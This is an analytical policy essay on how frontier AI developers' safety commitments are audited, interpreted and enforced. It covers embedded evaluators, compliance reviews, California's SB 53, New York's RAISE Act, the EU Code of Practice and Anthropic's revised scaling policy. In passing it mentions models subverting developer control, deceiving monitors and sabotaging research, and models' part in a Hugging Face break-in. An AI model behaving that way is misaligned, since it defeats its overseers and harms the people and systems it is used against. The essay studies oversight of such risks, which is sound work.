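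OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI, under "scoped rules of access", studying whether models try to subvert the company's control over them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of late September and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI measured itself against the easier of two promises. However, it described the agreements as a first phase, so it may still widen access.

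Evaluators also need to be free to publish their findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies privately sought significant control over publication because they feared trade secrets would reach their rivals. The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work.

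AI laboratories reasonably fear that outside auditors will leak their secrets, since someone who spends months inside one laboratory learns things that would be valuable to a competitor. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the method used to train a model may explain why it has learned to deceive its monitors. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended redactions that protect confidential information.

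An evaluator can accept some cuts if it may disclose that it made them. If an evaluator finds no sign of sabotage but never saw the training records, readers who know this will rightly trust the result less. Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is probably one of the agreement's most valuable terms. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations asked for similar openness in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They also wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

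### Auditing compliance with a safety framework

An embedded evaluator usually studies a particular risk, while a compliance review covers the company's promises. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) define such a review as an independent check of whether a company follows its own framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

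They describe three versions of a compliance review, which differ a great deal in strength.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluators | Accounting firm and specialists in each risk |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also computer code and monitoring systems |
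| Public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |

A minimalist review would have caught almost none of the disputed conduct in earlier cases. Its reviewers would not see which models staff were using, and the company could announce the review without revealing the result. A comprehensive review could compare the framework with records of what happened, which might have settled how OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.3-Codex. Staff may also tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their managers. Homewood and colleagues suggest repeating the two stronger versions every 12 months, but a developer may release several models in that time. A review triggered by each major release would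 suit AI better, though it would cost more.

Access also creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions such as logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room.

AVERI, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, wants to make such audits routine. Its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), sets out four levels of assurance. The higher the level, the more confident auditors can be in their conclusions. At level 1, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, using the same kind of connection customers use and a limited amount of private information. At level 2, they spend at least several months, interview staff, and see unredacted safety cases, past incidents and records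 of how the company allocates its computing power.

These computing records are especially useful when a company might relabel a model to avoid a commitment. A large training run uses a lot of computing power whatever the company calls the resulting model, so an auditor can start from the records and ask what each run produced. If the company supplies the list of models instead, it can leave out the ones it doesn't consider "frontier".

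The auditor should also choose which cases to examine. Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, gave outsiders access to new or changed models 40 times in a year and skipped the required tests in four of those cases. An auditor who picks 10 cases at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four:

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70.

With 20 cases the chance rises to about 95%. If Larkfield picks the cases, the chance can be zero.

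No company appears to have published a completed audit of compliance with its safety framework by early December 2026. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews. METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which is probably the closest precedent, but those reviews examine how the company assesses its risks, not whether it kept all its promises. AVERI plans pilot audits, although Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it mainly wants to make auditing possible for others. Anthropic also holds a certificate under the international standard ISO 27001, but that standard covers information security, not dangerous abilities.

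More audits should follow soon. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six signatories of the White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also don't need to have minimum standards for their technical controls until 31 January, so an auditor hired on time may have little to check at first.

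The accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor, an omission Desai (2026) criticizes in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well. Desai is right about this gap, though her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from strict auditor qualifications.

### Whether an auditor can do anything about a hollow text

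Gallagher complains that, with safety frameworks, companies write the standards that others grade them against. An auditor who can only certify compliance with the text must then pass a company whose text requires almost nothing. People often compare AI auditors with financial ones, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* does, but financial auditors check a company's accounts against standards the company didn't write.

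Suppose Larkfield promises "appropriate tests of every frontier model before release". During the year, it opens three equally capable models to the public. It calls the first a frontier model and tests it for two days. It calls the second a preview and the third an update, and tests neither. An auditor who can judge only by the wording of the promise finds one frontier model, released after tests that Larkfield considered appropriate, and certifies full compliance. The certificate is accurate, but customers who read it will trust Larkfield more than they should, so they might be better off without an audit. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a similar weakness, even after it added outside certification.

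This objection is strong against the vaguest promises, such as the Paris Call's clause on outside testing, but weaker against many real frameworks, which contain definite duties that a company can fail to meet. Under the existing wording, an auditor could have noticed that xAI's coding model was over the company's limit. An audit can also expose vague wording. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers translate a framework into a list of specific controls and check each one. To do that for "appropriate tests", an auditor has to write down what counts as appropriate, and will notice that the framework doesn't define it.

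Whether the public hears about this depends on the auditor's mandate. The table shows how two auditors might report on Larkfield.

| Larkfield's conduct | Auditor limited to the text | Auditor with a wider mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls two models a "preview" and an "update" | Leaves them out | Finds them in the records and reports that nobody tested them |
| Tests one model for two days | Accepts the tests as appropriate | Reports that the text sets no standard, and explains what two days of tests could have missed |
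| Decides that a preview is not a release | Adopts Larkfield's reading | Publishes the reading and gives the result under a stricter one |

The wider mandate would have to let the auditor choose what to examine, including models the company considers out of scope. It would also require two separate opinions, one on whether the company followed the text of its commitments and one on whether that text and the safeguards are adequate. If the auditor combined them, a company could advertise a good result on the first as if it covered the second. The auditor would list every clause too vague to test, and publish both opinions along with any limits on its access.

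Companies could fairly object that auditors who judge adequacy replace the company's policy views with their own. Reviewers disagree about what good practice is, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors can reduce this problem by judging adequacy against the company's stated aim, such as keeping the risk of mass casualties low, and by explaining which conclusions are uncertain.

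Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers another way to limit the auditor's discretion, by testing the developer's specific safety claims. If Larkfield claims that its monitoring would catch a model sabotaging its research, an auditor can stage sabotage and check whether the monitoring catches it. The result doesn't depend on how Larkfield defines "frontier" or "release". But Larkfield could claim very little, so the mandate should also let the auditor name serious risks that the company's claims don't cover.

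None of this works if the auditor is afraid of losing the client. Payment that doesn't depend on the findings helps, but a firm that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Multi-year contracts that the company cannot end over a bad report would reduce that pressure.

Insurers might reduce it further, because they lose money when a company's safeguards fail, even if the company did everything its written commitments require. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that insurers could require audits before they cover AI companies or businesses that rely on AI. One specialised insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI, partly because it wants somebody to check compliance with the standards it is writing. But insurers only have this incentive for losses they have agreed to cover, and few policies are likely to cover the catastrophes that safety frameworks are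 mainly meant to prevent.

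## Who interprets the commitments and what law adds

An auditor can show that a company has interpreted its own commitment narrowly, but usually has no power to decide whether that interpretation was allowed. If the commitment is voluntary, the company decides. A law can give that decision to a regulator or a court, which may matter more than the size of any fines.

### Companies as judges of their own promises

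OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the company's Safety Advisory Group the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The group also reviews the test results, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and sends its recommendations to the chief executive or a designee. Either can reject the recommendations or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. A board committee can review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

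Every company needs somebody to make these decisions, and its own experts know the models best. But the people who would have to delay the launch also decide whether to reappoint a member who keeps asking for expensive safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive approve the company's risk assessments. Anthropic gives more power to a body outside management than OpenAI does. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. None of these measures lets an outsider overrule the company's interpretation of its own policy.

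Both policies are full of self-judging clauses. For example, a model counts as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy only "if we conclude" that it has crossed a threshold. Treaties contain such clauses too, but judges have sometimes reviewed how they are used. In 2019 Russia told a World Trade Organization panel that it could not review Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian trade, because the treaty lets each country take the action "it considers necessary" for its security. The panel reviewed them anyway. It checked for itself whether an emergency in international relations existed, and it required Russia to act in good faith. Russia won the case, but only after the panel had examined the evidence. No such panel exists for a company's voluntary safety policy.

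In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described what it was like for the company to judge its own compliance. The next thresholds under the old policy concerned advanced weapons and automated AI research, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Reaching them would have required protection against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not build in time without pausing development, potentially for years. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track.

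His view that no unreasonable calls resulted deserves some weight, because he volunteered an account that was awkward for his employer. But pressure mostly affects borderline calls, where several answers are reasonable, so a company can make only reasonable calls and still consistently lean one way. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a lower threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling out that the model had reached this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which made it matter less whether the model had reached the threshold.

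Companies sometimes find that they have fallen short of their own commitments. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed the security part of its stricter "ASL-3" standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. The narrower version may well have been sensible, but Anthropic adopted it in the same month that it first activated the ASL-3 protections.

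### What three sets of rules require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives a large developer five main duties:

1. Publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages internal use.
2. Follow that framework.
3. Review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.
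4. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
5. Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how it manages them, or whether it follows the framework.

The law requires developers to describe their approach and then holds them to the description, but it does not set the thresholds or name the safeguards. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million.

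New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, applies from 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a third such law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

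Signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act's binding duties on systemic risk. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance some other way. Signatories must have a "state-of-the-art" framework, a term the Code defines as going beyond best practice, as METR notes in its example framework. They must define tiers of risk, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and not proceed when a risk is unacceptable. They also send the framework and a report on each model to the European Commission.

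| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Company chooses thresholds and safeguards | Company chooses thresholds and safeguards | Company chooses, but the result must keep risks acceptable |
| Who can act on a breach | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

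For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

The EU text also uses vague words. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes its requirement for safety mitigations "that are appropriate along the entire model lifecycle" and for "adequate" cybersecurity. "Appropriate" also weakened the testing promise in the Paris Call. The word is considerably stronger in the EU text because the developer doesn't have the last say on what it means. The Commission can disagree with the developer about what is appropriate, and the EU's courts can settle the dispute.

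### GPT-5.3-Codex under SB 53

Because SB 53 obliges companies to follow their own frameworks, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and its missing misalignment safeguards could have become a court case. The attorney general would have had to establish four things:

1. OpenAI is a large developer. With its revenue, this is easy.
2. The model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. OpenAI doesn't usually publish this number, but investigators could ask for it.
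3. The Preparedness Framework was the document that OpenAI had to follow under the law. This seems likely for February 2026, since OpenAI introduced its separate legal framework only in May.
4. The framework required the safeguards, and OpenAI did not have them.

Nearly all the argument would be about the fourth point. A judge would not have to accept OpenAI's reading just because OpenAI wrote the text, and the other reading has better support. But judges can be reluctant to penalise a plausible interpretation of unclear words. SB 53 excuses a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. That exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so good faith alone would not be a complete defence.

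A second claim, that OpenAI misled the public, looks weaker. Gallagher points out that OpenAI announced in the system card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the required standard. That is poor drafting at best, but it is hard to accuse OpenAI of concealing something it disclosed in the same document.

If the state won, the maximum fine for a single violation would be $1 million. Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation, of which it is about 0.00014%. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt the company more than the fine, and it would give every other developer a precedent for how to read an unclear framework.

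No authority appears to have brought such a case by early December 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told an audience in September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He may be investigating, or he may have decided that the case is weak or not worth the effort. The Midas Project, which made the complaint, cannot itself sue for the penalty. The law has therefore moved the power to interpret OpenAI's promise from the company to an official, which helps only if the official uses that power.

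Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also had not covered the break-in at Hugging Face (the most serious incident of the year), and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Winshell (2025) described in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* how legislators weakened the bill after the industry lobbied them.

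### Whether deception law reaches voluntary promises

Older US laws against deceptive business statements can apply to voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Since the late 1990s it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of *Hooked on Phonics*. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and rented out data collected under the old one.

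By analogy, a developer that told business customers it had tested a model for two weeks, when it had tested it for two days, could face a deception claim. The FTC would find it harder to act on a broken promise about the future. It would have to show that customers cared about the safety framework when they chose the product, and few of them read it. The promise would also have to be specific enough for the FTC to show that the company broke it. And if a company honestly intended to keep a promise but later changed its mind, that is not in itself deception. Even when the FTC wins, it usually gets an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company violates the order.

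State law can go further. In 2002 California's supreme court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its Asian factories. The court held that the statements were commercial speech even though Nike had made them in a public debate. Nike settled, so no court decided whether they were true. In 2004 California voters restricted such suits to people who had lost money or property, which would rule out most watchdogs today.

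Investors can sue as well, but courts have often treated corporate codes as aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code he promoted, finding that such a code was "inherently aspirational". AI companies can use the same defence, and some of their newer texts seem suited to it. Anthropic, for example, describes the safety goals in its current roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Vague wording makes a promise easier to keep and a failure to keep it less likely to count as deception.

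SB 53 fills part of this gap. According to ZwillGen's summary, it bars large developers from making false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks or whether they follow their frameworks, and the state does not have to show that a customer was misled. A developer could be liable for falsely claiming to have followed a voluntary policy, even if the law did not require it to follow that policy.

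### One document for the law and another for the public

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it praised the bill for requiring companies to answer for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said that its best-known framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would remain voluntary. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

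| Document | Status | Harm it concerns | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Voluntary | The most severe harms, "such as existential threats" | Company plans, with a duty to delay only in two scenarios |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Legal | Catastrophic risk under SB 53 | Risk tiers, but no binding safeguards, according to Gallagher |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Listed for each threshold, with a halt at "Critical" |
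| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Legal | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | "Appropriate" mitigations, and no deployment while risk is above "acceptable levels" |

The legal documents cover smaller disasters than the voluntary frameworks do, but require less specific safeguards. OpenAI's two documents are the clearest example because they describe dangerous cyber abilities in almost the same words. Under the voluntary framework, OpenAI must halt development if a model reaches the top level. The legal document has no such requirement for its top tier, and OpenAI promises only to follow the general process of assessing the remaining risk and reducing it to a level it considers acceptable.

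The legal framework also lacks the sentence on misalignment safeguards that caused the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If the same thing happened now, OpenAI could argue that it had broken at most a voluntary policy. The attorney general could reply that the legal framework describes the two frameworks as "together" setting out OpenAI's practices and refers readers to the voluntary one for details of who makes decisions. A court might then treat some of the voluntary text as part of the legal framework, but this case would be harder to win than one about a sentence in the legal framework itself.

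The split between legal and voluntary frameworks has some justification. SB 53 and the EU Code each require particular topics, and a company may reasonably want a shorter policy about the risks that worry it most. OpenAI's legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, which its voluntary one had dropped, though OpenAI describes its approach there as "exploratory". If every ambitious sentence could lead to a penalty, lawyers would remove those sentences, and the public would lose the voluntary document too.

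That last argument is also an admission that the companies are unwilling to be legally bound by their better promises. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensifies. This is true only of the commitments a company puts in the legal document. Two months after writing this, Anthropic openly abandoned its most famous safety commitment.

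### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and turned most of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It committed to following only some of these recommendations unconditionally. In place of the old requirements, the company promised a public roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a detailed Risk Report.

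Anthropic gives competition as the main reason. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the best models. GovAI sees a second reason in the incentives Karnofsky described.

Karnofsky's argument also rests on what he calls a "grey zone", in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping with chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this zone. A company that paused alone during that time would have trouble persuading governments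 to act, and might appear to be raising a false alarm.

Critics cared more about whether Anthropic had promised a pause than about whether a pause was wise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that nobody has committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time", and reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another commenter thought people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, but he had already conceded in the post that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

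The original idea included an exception for a company whose rivals raced ahead. In METR's 2023 description, which Karnofsky quotes, a company that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its continued development was no longer safe. That statement would have been embarrassing, which was part of its value. Anthropic avoided having to make it by rewriting the policy before it needed the exception. The new version keeps a weaker form of this requirement. If Anthropic relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, and if it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must also explain how Anthropic compares with its competitors.

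Version 3.4, the latest, dated 8 July 2026, keeps two commitments to delay, both only for "highly capable" models. Anthropic will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all those who have such models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither commitment covers a close race against even one careless rival, which is when people most wanted the old promise to hold. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

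The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the gain. Version 3.4 clarifies that the second test compares progress with its earlier pace, not with the pace it would have had without AI tools. Suppose progress would have slowed to 40% of its former rate, and AI tools bring it back up to 100%. The tools have made research two and a half times as fast as it would have been, but the second test is not met. Anthropic explains that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. This is reasonable, and the changelog states it plainly. But the two commitments to delay and the main requirement for outside review also depend on this definition, so changing the test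 narrowed all three.

Some later changes did not favour Anthropic. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its power over external reviews, and version 3.4 requires the company to disclose each removal from a public Risk Report.

### Who else could write the standards

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House on AI, sees SB 53's open-ended design as a strength. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. His view has some support, since tests that were difficult for the best models one year are often useless the next. The approach is also politically realistic. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

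Karnofsky describes how voluntary safety practices could still become law. Companies try out a practice, show that it doesn't slow them down much, and legislators then require it of everyone. Separate legal documents interfere with that process, because if companies put their best practices in the voluntary document and the minimum in the legal one, the law will keep enforcing the minimum.

Gallagher prefers the model of financial accounting. In the United States, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards. Listed companies fund the board through compulsory fees, so none of them can threaten to withdraw support. An equivalent for AI could define terms such as "internal deployment" and "frontier model" for everyone, so Anthropic and OpenAI would no longer interpret terms they had written themselves.

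The history of accounting suggests that this would reduce the problem but not end it. Enron kept large debts out of its accounts through partnerships, using a rule that allowed this if outsiders supplied equity worth at least 3% of a partnership's assets. After Enron collapsed, the board introduced a test based on who would bear the losses. But the board has also given way to pressure: in 1994, after heavy lobbying and a hostile Senate vote, it dropped a plan to make companies count stock options as an expense, and did not bring the rule in for another ten years. Accountants broadly agree on how to measure profit, but there is much less agreement on how to measure whether a model could sabotage its developer. An AI board should therefore probably begin with definitions, deadlines and reporting formats, and leave the choice of safeguards until later.

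Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed a more flexible system. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. AI companies would have to choose a regulator and pay for its services. Private regulators could update their methods faster than a legislature and hire people whom a government can't afford.

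Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around for favourable credit ratings. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licences of regulators that don't deliver. That works for frequent harms, but catastrophes are too rare to show which regulators are failing. If a regulator has ten clients, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, there is still about a 90% chance that none of them will cause one that year (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The government would have to judge regulators by their methods instead, and would need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

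In June, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone "is not sufficient for advanced AI" and that states should keep their full powers unless Congress passes a strong federal law. It also wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous releases (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*), as its critics had long demanded. The White House had recommended nearly the opposite in March. According to Gallagher, it asked Congress to override state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

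On 21 August, a month after disclosing its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

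Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suspected a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the staff and technology, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. His objection has limited force while the framework duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become stronger if legislators lowered that figure.

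OpenAI was already paying for much of this monitoring, so a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had not started. That is a selfish reason to support a good rule, but regulators can use it, since a company that has adopted an expensive safeguard gains when its competitors have to do the same. The amendment would also have covered the July incident, which happened before any release. But a duty to monitor for "serious" incidents would need a definition of "serious", and if legislators let each company's framework define it, OpenAI would still be interpreting its own promise.
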